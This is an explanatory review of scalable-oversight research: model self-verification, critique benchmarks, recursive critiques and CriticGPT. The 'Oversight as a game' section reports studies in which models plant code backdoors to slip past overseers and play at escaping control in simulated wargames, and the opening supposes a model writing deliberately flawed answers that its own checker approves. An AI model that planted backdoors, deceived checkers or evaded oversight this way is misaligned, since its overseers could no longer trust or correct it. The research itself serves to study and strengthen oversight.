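When a model judges its own answers, the writer and the checker always improve together, but in practice they may not. Human checkers don't get better when a developer trains a larger model. A developer may also want an older, weaker model to check a new one, because a new model that deliberately wrote flawed answers could also approve them. Measurements of self-checking are weak evidence about either case.

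### Two strengths instead of one

Suppose a writer has strength w, a checker has strength c, and T(w, c) is the checker's true negative rate on the writer's answers. The two competing trends described earlier would make T rise with c and fall with w. Self-checking studies measure only T(s, s), where both have the same strength s. A small increase in s changes it at the rate

dT(s, s)/ds = ∂T/∂w + ∂T/∂c

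Here ∂T/∂w is the effect of a stronger writer and ∂T/∂c is the effect of a stronger checker. If they cancel out, self-checking looks stable even if both effects are large. When the checker is a person or a fixed trusted model, only the effect of the stronger writer applies. A trusted model that always trails the newest one by k has a true negative rate of T(s, s − k), which starts lower but may hold steady.

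Song and colleagues varied generator and verifier strength separately in the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, using both multiple-choice verdicts and reasoned scores. The GV gap rose with the verifier's pretraining compute when the generator was fixed, and fell as the generator's compute rose when the verifier was fixed. They attribute the fall to errors becoming harder to detect.

The rise is good evidence that larger verifiers judge better, because the verifiers in that comparison all filter answers from the same generator. The fall is harder to interpret because the grid uses the absolute gap, which can shrink just because the generator has improved. When a smaller model checked a larger one, the gap wasn't always positive, so filtering sometimes brought no improvement.

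### Stronger writers make errors that are harder to catch

The experiments in *Variation in Verification* avoid this problem by measuring how often verifiers reject wrong answers. The researchers used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each of the 15 models served as both generator and verifier, which gives 225 pairings. The problems had known answers:

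- 2,347 mathematics problems, ranging from school level to competitions
- 1,196 multiple-choice questions testing college-level knowledge
- 901 multiple-choice questions that required reasoning in ordinary language

Each model wrote 64 answers to every problem. The verifiers checked eight of them, half right and half wrong where possible, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

Stronger generators tend to fail on harder problems, so it would be unfair to compare all their errors with all those of weaker generators. The researchers calculated the true negative rate only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, using one randomly chosen wrong answer from each generator for each problem. They repeated the random choice eight times and averaged the results.

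The true negative rate fell steeply as the writer got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three domains and for nearly all verifiers. Verifiers accepted most correct answers, and slightly more when the writer was stronger. At a true negative rate of 17%, even a verifier that accepts every correct answer has a balanced accuracy of only 58.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

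At these rates, the verifier misses 32% of the weaker writer's errors and 83% of the stronger writer's. The stronger writer would have to make about 61% fewer errors than the weaker one to keep the number of undetected errors the same. This is a rough estimate, since the rates come from problems on which even the strongest generators sometimes failed.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for superficial errors, namely self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these. One problem asked for the probability that two people who each choose at random from the first six primes get an even sum. The correct answer is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted this case as even and concluded that the probability was 100%. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B,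 rejected this answer. A stronger generator is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, leaving no contradiction for the verifier to notice.

### What the checker's own skill contributes

As problems became easier, verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of correct answers (the true positive rate), but the share of wrong answers they rejected (the true negative rate) showed no clear trend. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct answers across all 15 models.

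This seems to happen because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On a hard problem, their own solution may be wrong, which leads them to reject a correct answer. In the hard group, 39.1% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained an error in its own solution. One problem asks for the probability that two bags end up with the same contents after Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's and Bob moves a random ball back. The small Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3. GPT-4o first counted two of the six balls in Bob's bag as ones that would work, but then counted only one specific ball, gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the answer.

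Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It changed when the researchers separated problems by difficulty:

- **Medium problems.** Verification improved steadily with solving skill, with a correlation above 0.9. The improvement was modest, though. On mathematics problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and had a balanced accuracy of about 0.75. A model that solved about 50% reached roughly 0.70.
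- **Hard problems.** Better solvers were hardly better verifiers. On mathematics problems with an average success rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 0.7. In the other two domains, verification stayed flat on hard problems.
- **Easy problems.** Verifiers that could solve nearly everything still differed. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all of them, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1.

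According to the paper's introduction, solving skill helps with verification on hard problems only once it passes a threshold. The detailed results show the plateau but no model that gets past it, so the threshold is a plausible guess about stronger models. On easy problems, the remaining differences probably depend on whether a verifier notices subtle errors, which it may miss even if it can solve the problem.

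These results bear on how much a weaker overseer can reliably check. A checker that can't solve a problem can't rely on comparing the solution with its own answer, which is one of its main methods. Even one that can solve the problem may approve a wrong solution if it is coherent.

Most of these verifiers wrote only short explanations, so the researchers also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, where they reason at length before answering. Unlike the other verifiers, these two caught a larger share of errors when problems were easier. They still caught a smaller share of errors by strong writers than by weak ones. Detection also fell with stronger writers when the verifier was the much larger Qwen3-235B, and when prompts told the verifier to solve the problem first or to check the solution step by step.

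### A stronger checker or a weaker writer

A stronger checker helped least with the strongest writers. The researchers compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as checkers, measuring how much accuracy rose when each filtered a writer model's answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the writers improved, because both checkers missed more errors. On answers by strong writers, neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. On language reasoning with the strongest writer, both checkers rejected less than half of the wrong answers, and GPT-4o rejected a smaller share than Qwen2.5-7B.

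Strong generators also leave less room for filtering to help, which partly explains these small improvements. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is far behind the leading models of 2026. In this comparison, moving from a small open model to GPT-4o wasn't enough to produce a large improvement, but a much larger difference in strength might be.

Alternatively, people could use a writer whose errors their checker can catch. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. Filtering helped most with weak to medium writers, which made many errors that GPT-4o could detect but still produced enough correct answers to keep. An overseer who chooses a slightly weaker writer may therefore lose less accuracy than the unfiltered gap suggests. This works only on problems that the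 weaker writer can sometimes solve.

### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

Two equally strong checkers can differ in how useful they are if one of them shares more of the writer's mistakes. Suppose a checker solves each problem itself and accepts only answers that match its own. Its true negative rate is then

1 − P(the checker reaches the same wrong answer, given that the writer is wrong)

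Suppose a checker always gets a three-option question wrong. It rejects every correct answer, so its true positive rate is zero. When the writer is also wrong, each model has picked one of the two wrong options. If their choices are unrelated, they match half the time, and the checker accepts the wrong answer whenever they match. Its true negative rate is then 50% and its balanced accuracy is 25%, below the 50% expected from guessing. *Variation in Verification* uses this mechanism to explain why balanced accuracy fell below 50% on hard language-reasoning problems.

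If both models favor the same wrong option, the true negative rate also drops to zero. With ten options, models whose errors are unrelated would pick the same wrong one only one time in nine, but a shared misconception removes this protection too.

Some evidence suggests that a dissimilar checker helps. Lu and colleagues found only small gains from self-checking, but found verification across model families particularly effective. Models from one family could share errors, perhaps because they learned from similar data, which would explain this result, although families also differ in how well they have learned to judge answers. Shared errors may also have contributed to the drop from 68% to 17%, since Qwen2.5-72B was checking a Llama model in the first case and another Qwen model in the second. They are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because verifiers from other families also rejected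 fewer errors by stronger writers.

Asking the same checker several times removes only its random mistakes. Adding a different checker can help more, depending on how much the errors they miss overlap. If each independently misses 40% of errors, both will miss only 16%, but if they miss the same errors, the figure stays at 40%.

### Oversight as a game

In the studies so far, the writer makes honest mistakes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, consider a writer that tries to defeat the checker. They model oversight as a game between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", the model that tries to get past it. Models play both roles against one another, and each gets a separate rating for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

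p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is Houdini's. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compare these ratings with general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expect the game ratings to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line with general ability once it can, and level off when it can't play any better. They first tested this shape on a simple counting game, where it fitted fairly well. For each of the other games, they kept only the parts of the curve that the data supported.

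Suppose each point of general ability on the rising part adds m_G points to a model's Guard rating and m_H points to its Houdini rating. If the overseer and the overseen model both gain Δ points of general ability, the Guard's lead changes by (m_G − m_H)Δ, so oversight keeps pace if m_G is at least m_H. If only the overseen model gains Δ points, the Guard's lead shrinks by m_HΔ.

Engels and colleagues tested up to 14 models in four games:

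| Game | The overseer's task | Ratings as general ability rises | Estimated success with a 400-point disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers have to find and vote out one secret enemy | Both rise, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge reads two models arguing for opposite answers and picks one | The overseer's rises, the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden behaviour that a model has added to a program | Both rise, the overseen model's faster | 10.0% |
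| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | The overseer's rises, the overseen model's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The ratings are encouraging in every game except Backdoor Code, since they suggest the overseer gains at least as much from general ability as the model it oversees. The estimated success rates are much less encouraging. A debate judge who guessed would be right half the time, so a success rate of 51.7% means the oversight has almost no value. The low figure for Wargames suggests the game favours the escaping system from the start.

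However, these success rates for a 400-point disadvantage are extrapolated from the fitted lines, because the tested models span only 274 Chatbot Arena points, from 1103 to 1377. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models didn't get past the weakest overseers much more than half the time, yet the extrapolation gives the overseer only a 10.0% chance of success at that disadvantage.

The estimates also assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed. If m_G and m_H are both 1, the chance of success with n equal steps is

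p(n) = (1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))^(−n)

where Δ is now the general-ability difference between the first overseer and the final model, and A is the Guard's rating advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. More steps make each check easier but add another chance of failure. For example, if both Δ and A are 400, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three steps 56%. If A is zero, a single step is best, with a success rate of 9%. Intermediate overseers therefore help only if the task favours the overseer to begin with. The formula also treats the steps as independent, which would be too optimistic if successive overseers had the same blind spots.

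The Backdoor Code results on subtle flaws differ from those of the mathematics experiments. To succeed, a backdoored program had to pass its original tests, produce a wrong output on an input that the overseen model chose, and avoid being flagged in a majority of the overseer's five judgements. Stronger models succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked. Overseers caught working backdoors by strong models about as often as those by weak ones. Engels and colleagues note that many of these backdoors would be obvious to a person, since they only had to pass automated tests. The game may therefore have given strong models little reason to make their backdoors subtler.

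All the games rely on telling a model to act as an adversary. Engels and colleagues caution that describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. Their results are more useful for thinking about competing rates of improvement than for forecasting how often oversight will fail.

### A weaker critic that helps a stronger writer

A weak model may be able to help a stronger one without judging whether its answer is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write an answer, a weaker model criticize it, and the strong model revise it. The critique could be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case. On competition mathematics, the strong model was Qwen3-8B and the critic was Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.0% of the problems on its own.

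The table shows the share of questions that the strong model got right. In the columns for 16 attempts, a question counts as solved if any attempt was correct. On the other two tests, the strong model was Microsoft's Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, and the critic was a version with 3.8 billion.

| Test | One attempt, alone | One attempt, revised | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
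| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |

The AIME gain is very small. The two years together contain 60 problems, so the rise from 71.7% to 75.0% is a difference of two problems. With two or four attempts, the strong model did equally well with and without critiques.

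The comparison also doesn't fully control for extra computation. Jin and colleagues matched the number of final answers, but each revised answer also required a first draft and a critique. They didn't test the strong model revising its answer with no critique, or with one of its own. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the second try, as the 2022 experiments on revising summaries suggested.

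A further experiment suggests that the value of the critique depends on the task. For each question, the researchers looked for a critique that had made the strong model replace a right answer with a wrong one, then reused it for all 16 attempts. On IFEval, the strong model still solved 88.0% of the questions, keeping most of its improvement over 77.8% even with critiques chosen for being harmful. On GPQA Diamond, the figure fell to 83.3%, slightly below the strong model's result without revision. Good critiques seem to matter more on GPQA Diamond, although reusing one critique may also have made the 16 attempts less varied.

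Jin and colleagues also trained strong models on answers improved using critiques from weak models. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, which a weak overseer may be unable to judge reliably. On 121 held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% during training but fell to 39.3% by the end.

In these experiments the strong model decided what to do with a critique, whereas the C measure in the 2022 study relied on a person to decide whether the critique was valid. A weak critic can help this way if the writer is trying to get the answer right and has overlooked something it could fix. A writer trying to get a flawed answer accepted could ignore the critique, and someone would still have to notice that it had.

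## Critique benchmarks across model sizes and families

Jin and colleagues found that a strong model followed instructions better with critiques than without them, even when the critiques were chosen for being harmful. A critique can therefore improve an answer without correctly identifying what was wrong with it. The ability that a critique benchmark measures depends on how its builders define a good critique.

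### Four ways to score a critique

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school mathematics problem in which razors cost $4 for a pack of four, the second pack is free, and Heather has a $2 coupon. The task is to find the cost of each razor if she takes two packs. A model charges her for both packs and answers 75 cents. According to the critique, this answer is incorrect because the second pack is free, so she pays $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each.

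Suppose another critic also concluded "incorrect", but only because it wrongly claimed that a pack holds three razors. Benchmarks use four main scoring methods, which would give this bad critique very different scores.

| What earns credit | Credit for the bad critique | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict agrees with a correct/incorrect label | Full | D only |
| A judge, usually a language model, rates the text highly | Little, if the judge notices the mistake | C, as far as the judge is reliable |
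| The critique names a flaw that experts have recorded | None | C, except for real flaws that the experts missed |
| The answer is right after revision | Full, if the reviser solves the problem afresh | A mixture of criticizing and problem-solving |

None of these scores is exactly C as Saunders and colleagues calculate it, because nobody uses the critiques to choose between two answers. The scales for D and C also differ, so most benchmarks can show whether each rises with model size but not whether the CD gap is closing.

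### From near chance to steady gains

Luo and colleagues tested critics on about 3,000 answers that Google's PaLM-2 models gave to mathematics problems, coding tasks and questions about common misconceptions. The researchers chose convincing wrong answers, such as the wrong result that a model gave most often. They also preferred questions that a model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly.

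Small and medium-sized models did little better than guessing on all three kinds of task. PaLM-2-L, the largest pretrained model tested, was clearly better than chance on mathematics and misconceptions, but its accuracy on code was only 54.14%. Luo and colleagues took this as evidence that critique ability emerges only in large models. Using difficult examples may have made the change look more abrupt, since a small model's ability to catch obvious errors would add little to its score.

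Larger PaLM-2 models were better at judging their own answers to mathematics problems, but models of every size were close to chance on questions about misconceptions. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model may catch a calculation error when it checks its answer, but a false belief that led to the answer will still be present during the check.

These results concern discriminator ability (D), because the researchers scored only the models' verdicts and not the analysis written before each one. They argued that sound reasoning and correct conclusions usually go together.

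Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, also scored the text of the critiques. They compared 35 models on nine kinds of task, including translation, chat, mathematics and code. Each model gave answers a numerical score and wrote critiques of them. The researchers compared the scores with human ratings, and GPT-4 rated the critiques from 1 to 10. To make these ratings more consistent, they also gave GPT-4 a reference critique that human experts had revised, with its rating fixed at 8.

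| Model | Rating of its critiques | Correlation of its scores with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | 3.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion | 3.70 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion | 4.12 | 0.33 |
| Qwen Chat, 7 billion | 4.05 | −0.08 |
| Qwen Chat, 14 billion | 4.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen Chat, 72 billion | 5.57 | 0.43 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 5.20 | 0.49 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 6.03 | 0.59 |
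| GPT-4-turbo | 7.84 | 0.64 |

Critique ratings and agreement with people's scores both rise with model size in every family, but the family matters at least as much as size. The smaller InternLM2 model beat the largest Llama 2 model on both measures with a tenth of the parameters. A model can also do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. Qwen 14B wrote higher-rated critiques than Llama 2 70B, but its scores agreed much less with people's.

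Training on critiques sometimes makes up for smaller size. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on critiques by GPT-4, got a rating of 4.21, slightly above Llama 2 70B. But TigerScore, another model of the same size with critique training, got 3.31, lower than the ordinary 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

GPT-4-turbo's own rating may be too high, because it drafted the reference critiques that the experts revised. Seeing those references did raise the correlation between its ratings of critiques and human ratings from 0.47 to 0.66, compared with an average of 0.79 for people.

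The study also found that errors in better answers were more often subtle. Annotators classed 75% of the errors in low-quality answers as obvious and 9% as subtle, compared with 20% and 48% in high-quality answers. The average rating of critiques fell from 5.14 on low-quality answers to 4.66 on high-quality ones.

### A possible threshold at 30 billion parameters

*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to answers about images. It includes 4,471 answers across more than 500 tasks and again evaluates both verdicts and written critiques. GPT-4.1 was the judge, using reference critiques by GPT-4o that were assigned a score of 8 points.

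| Model | Correct verdicts | Rating of its critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 54.6% | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 74.2% | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 78.3% | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 77.7% | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 82.9% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 83.4% | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.8% | 5.9 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that critique ability improves consistently with size within a model family, and that a model may need about 30 billion parameters to be an effective critic. The accuracy of the models' verdicts supports the first conclusion but gives little support to the second. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was almost as accurate as Gemma 3 27B, and Llama 4 Maverick, which has well over 30 billion parameters, was less accurate than either. In the Gemma family, most of the improvement came between 4 and 12 billion parameters.

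The ratings of the critique text follow model size less consistently. Qwen2.5-VL 32B was rated much higher than the 72B version and also outscored the reference critiques. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the 32B model's longer critiques, since GPT-4.1 tended to rate longer critiques higher and no model that wrote short ones averaged above 8. A longer critique may well be more thorough, but it also takes a person longer to check. The evidence here that D rises with size is therefore stronger than the evidence that C does.

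Zeng and colleagues also had nine models choose the better of two answers, which is close to the best-of-N test with N = 2. The models chose correctly 73–87% of the time between a low-quality and a medium-quality answer, and 48–72% of the time between a medium-quality and a high-quality answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the second comparison, and several models were near chance.

### Scoring a critique by the correction

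Researchers can evaluate critiques without a judge by checking whether they lead to right answers. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models criticize a solution and then correct it, using 2,093 mathematics, science and general reasoning problems with known answers. A critique counted as good if the correction was right.

When models critiqued their own solutions, only o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, ended up with more right answers than it started with. Some conventional models, which had initially solved the problems about as well, ended up with fewer. The conventional models included Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, so having many parameters wasn't enough to make self-critique useful.

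This method is weak because the same model writes the critique and the correction. A model that is good at solving problems can ignore the original solution, write a new one and get full credit. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompts and screened the outputs to limit this, but even a correction based on the critique depends partly on the model's skill at solving problems.

Lan and colleagues separated critique from revision by giving one reviser critiques from different sources. On mathematics and coding tasks, Llama 2 70B produced a right answer 5.3% of the time with its own critiques, 12.5% with critiques by InternLM2 20B and 42.3% with human-revised critiques. Better critiques clearly helped, but the last figure probably overstates how much, because the people and the model that prepared those critiques had the correct answers and may have revealed some of them.

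Across all the models in that study, accuracy on these tasks was slightly lower with self-written critiques (13.0%) than with no critique (14.4%). But the critiques helped a little on translation, chat and other tasks without a single right answer.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The bad critique of the razor problem correctly rejected the answer but gave a wrong reason. Such cases measure the gap between critique and discrimination (the CD gap) most directly, because the model recognizes a flawed answer without giving a person a correct reason to act on.

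Tang and colleagues had people rate critiques from CriticBench, an existing benchmark that scores only verdicts. (Luo and colleagues have a different benchmark with the same name.) The figures are shares of all the critiques.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Surprisingly, 78% of critiques with a wrong verdict were of high quality, compared with 68% of those with a right verdict. If this holds more widely, Luo and colleagues relied on a poor assumption when they scored only the verdict.

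However, 32% isn't the rate of false reasons. A critique can be low-quality because it is vague, and the right verdicts include cases where the model accepted a sound answer and had no flaw to report.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested models on solutions whose errors experts had described. The solutions came from medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar. Models judged each solution and named any error they found. Another model then decided whether this was the error the expert had recorded.

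The best model named the recorded error in 80.4% of flawed medical answers, 87.4% of flawed solutions to theorem-based problems and 69.1% of flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it named the recorded error less often. Two models with the same D can therefore have different CD gaps. The difference is hard to quantify because Recchia and colleagues report verdicts as F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that are accepted.

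Matching also fails to credit some valid critiques. Even when the researchers gave o3 the correct science solution next to the flawed one and asked it to describe the first error, its description matched the expert's only 78.5% of the time. Some of the 31% that the best model missed will therefore be disagreements about where a solution first goes wrong.

None of these results shows how often models of different sizes reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Thorat and colleagues collected summaries with planted errors, which allow a rough estimate. Dividing a model's points for detecting and explaining errors by the share of flawed summaries it rejected gives the average quality of its explanations when it correctly rejected a summary.

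| Model | Flawed summaries rejected | Explanation points per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 42% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 87% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 52% | 0.75 |

If every explanation were either fully right or fully wrong, about 70–75% of the small models' correct rejections would have been made for a wrong reason, compared with 25–30% of the large models'. This is a big improvement with scale, although part of the difference comes from the small models' lucky rejections. The large models also miss about half of the errors.

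A person checking a verdict can also miss bad reasoning behind it when the verdict is right. For their programming data, Recchia and colleagues used GPT-4's explanations of why a program was right or wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), an extended version of the paper, reports that programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 explanations that reached the right verdict. This isn't a natural error rate, because GPT-4 had judged every flawed program in the set to be correct and explained the bugs only after being told in the prompt that there was one to find.

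Recchia and colleagues then tested whether models and programmers could name the fault in such explanations.

| Explanation | Best model named the fault | Programmers named the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Right verdict, faulty reasoning | 40.1% | 26.4% |

The figures are low partly because the programmers disagreed about what counts as the fault. Both models and people also often overlooked subtle errors in explanations whose conclusions were right.

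This affects how to interpret C, which relies on a person to reject invalid critiques. If the person accepts a false objection to an answer that is flawed for another reason, they still make the right selection, so C rises and the CD gap looks smaller. The mistake does no harm when choosing between two answers, but someone using the critique to repair a program would change the wrong line and leave the bug in place.

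The newest models in these tests, o3 and Claude Opus 4, date from the first half of 2025, so the performance levels are out of date for the leading models of 2026. The comparisons between verdicts and reasons are more likely to remain informative.

### Whether critiques of critiques are easier

If people struggle to check a critique, a critique of that critique might help them. This puts into practice the extra rounds in Irving and colleagues' complexity analogy. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether each further level is easier again.

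In their experiments, a "critique" is a judgement of two answers to a multiple-choice question, with reasons and a final choice. In a critique of critiques, someone reads the two answers and two critiques of them, then also chooses an answer. The score at every level is the share of questions answered correctly, so it doesn't measure whether participants correctly identified what was wrong with a critique.

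The human-human experiment had 32 participants with bachelor's degrees and 64 questions for each of five tasks. Because reading critiques as well as answers adds work, Wen and colleagues controlled for effort by counting each answer or critique as one unit. A critique of critiques takes five units in total, the same as two answers and a majority vote among three separate critiques of them. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

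| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Majority of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at each level, and participants mostly became faster and more confident. But most of the extra level's advantage disappeared under the control. A critique of critiques beat the majority of three critiques by 0 to 4 points, averaging 1.6 points, or one question out of 64. On Chinese reading, asking more people accounted for the whole gain. The researchers also tried a third level on English reading and mathematics, where it beat the best majority vote of equal effort by 3.9 and 2.6 points respectively.

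The control therefore only weakly supports the claim. These differences are too small to establish with 64 questions, and greater accuracy might only mean that participants had more material to work with. Participants did more than count the earlier choices, since their judgement was more accurate than a simple vote among those choices.

The human-AI experiment more closely resembles oversight. The same participants judged answers and critiques by Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most of them. The table again shows the percentage of correct choices.

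| Task and model | Model alone | People alone | People judging answers | People judging critiques | People judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7 billion | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72 billion | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

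In all four settings, people who read the model's answers did better than people alone or the model alone. This is encouraging for oversight of models that outperform their overseers. The evidence for adding more levels is less convincing, because judging critiques beat judging answers in three settings, but going up one more level lowered accuracy in three. Wen and colleagues don't report an effort control for this experiment.

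People also added less to the larger model. Adding people improved the judging of answers by 7.0 points over the 7-billion-parameter model alone on both tasks, but over the 72-billion-parameter model by 5.5 points in mathematics and 1.6 in English. This is only a hint of a worrying trend, because there were so few questions.

The choice of questions probably made the task easier. Wen and colleagues left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, the model's two answers will often disagree, so the reader can tell that at least one is wrong. Comparing answers would not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, but the experiment excludes those mistakes.

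In the AI-AI experiment, where models did every step, Wen and colleagues found that most models struggled to improve on their original answers at any level of critique. They looked more closely at Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B on questions that each model got right less than 70% of the time. Accuracy fell in four of the six comparisons between critiques and critiques of critiques, with changes ranging from −5.3 to +0.8 points. When both original answers were wrong, Qwen2.5's critiques reached the right answer 1.1% of the time, so the model was mostly choosing between the two answers it was given.

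Lan and colleagues tested the question more directly by having models rate critiques and comparing the ratings with those of human experts. Averaged over all models, the correlation with expert ratings was 0.36 for answers but only 0.23 for critiques, even though the models saw a reference critique when rating critiques. Larger models weren't reliably better. InternLM2's ratings of critiques were almost unrelated to the experts' at both 7 and 20 billion parameters, although it was one of the better models at rating answers.

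Whether critiques were harder to rate than answers depended on the task. On chat, translation and similar tasks, the average correlation was 0.27 for answers but only 0.03 for critiques. On mathematics and code, it was slightly higher for critiques (0.23) than for answers (0.19), perhaps because critiques there make definite claims that a model can check. GPT-4-turbo rated answers and critiques almost equally well, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.63, so the extra difficulty of judging critiques may disappear in stronger models.

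## Finding bugs in code

Unlike summaries, code can be checked by running it. Developers write tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test takes little effort to run, but it checks only the behaviour it was written to cover. People still have to judge whether code is secure, well designed and correct on inputs that nobody thought to test.

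*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives the example of a function that should make n separate empty lists but, because of a faulty line, makes n references to a single list. The code passes a test that only looks for n empty lists, but fails one that adds an item to one list, because the item appears in all of them. The failure proves that the code is wrong but doesn't explain why, whereas a critique could point out that the lists are all the same list. Tests can therefore make the verdict (D) strong while the explanation (C) stays weak.

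In another example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only in the folder "/safedir". The function checks whether a file's path begins with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir2". Ordinary tests would probably miss this security flaw, but the critic they had trained pointed it out.

### A critic trained on planted bugs

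The critic model CriticGPT came from the first large test of critiques on realistic programming work, by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI. They extended the 2022 method of Saunders and colleagues by using larger models from the GPT-4 family and adding reinforcement learning. They took questions from ChatGPT's training data and kept those whose answers were mostly Python code.

Contractors edited the answers to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. The planted bugs served as the ground truth, as the planted flaws did in the 2022 study.

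The same contractors then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score highly on it. Critics trained only on unedited answers did much worse. The researchers suspect this is because people agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

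For comparison, contractors also wrote critiques by hand. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

On the planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. Contractors caught the fewest bugs, ChatGPT caught many more when prompted for a critique, and CriticGPT caught the most, though the paper shows these results only in a bar chart, without exact figures. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' result mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

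The researchers also used bugs that raters had already found in ChatGPT's answers. For these bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human critiques 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's critiques 62.7% of the time. These natural bugs were less severe and easier to find than the planted ones.

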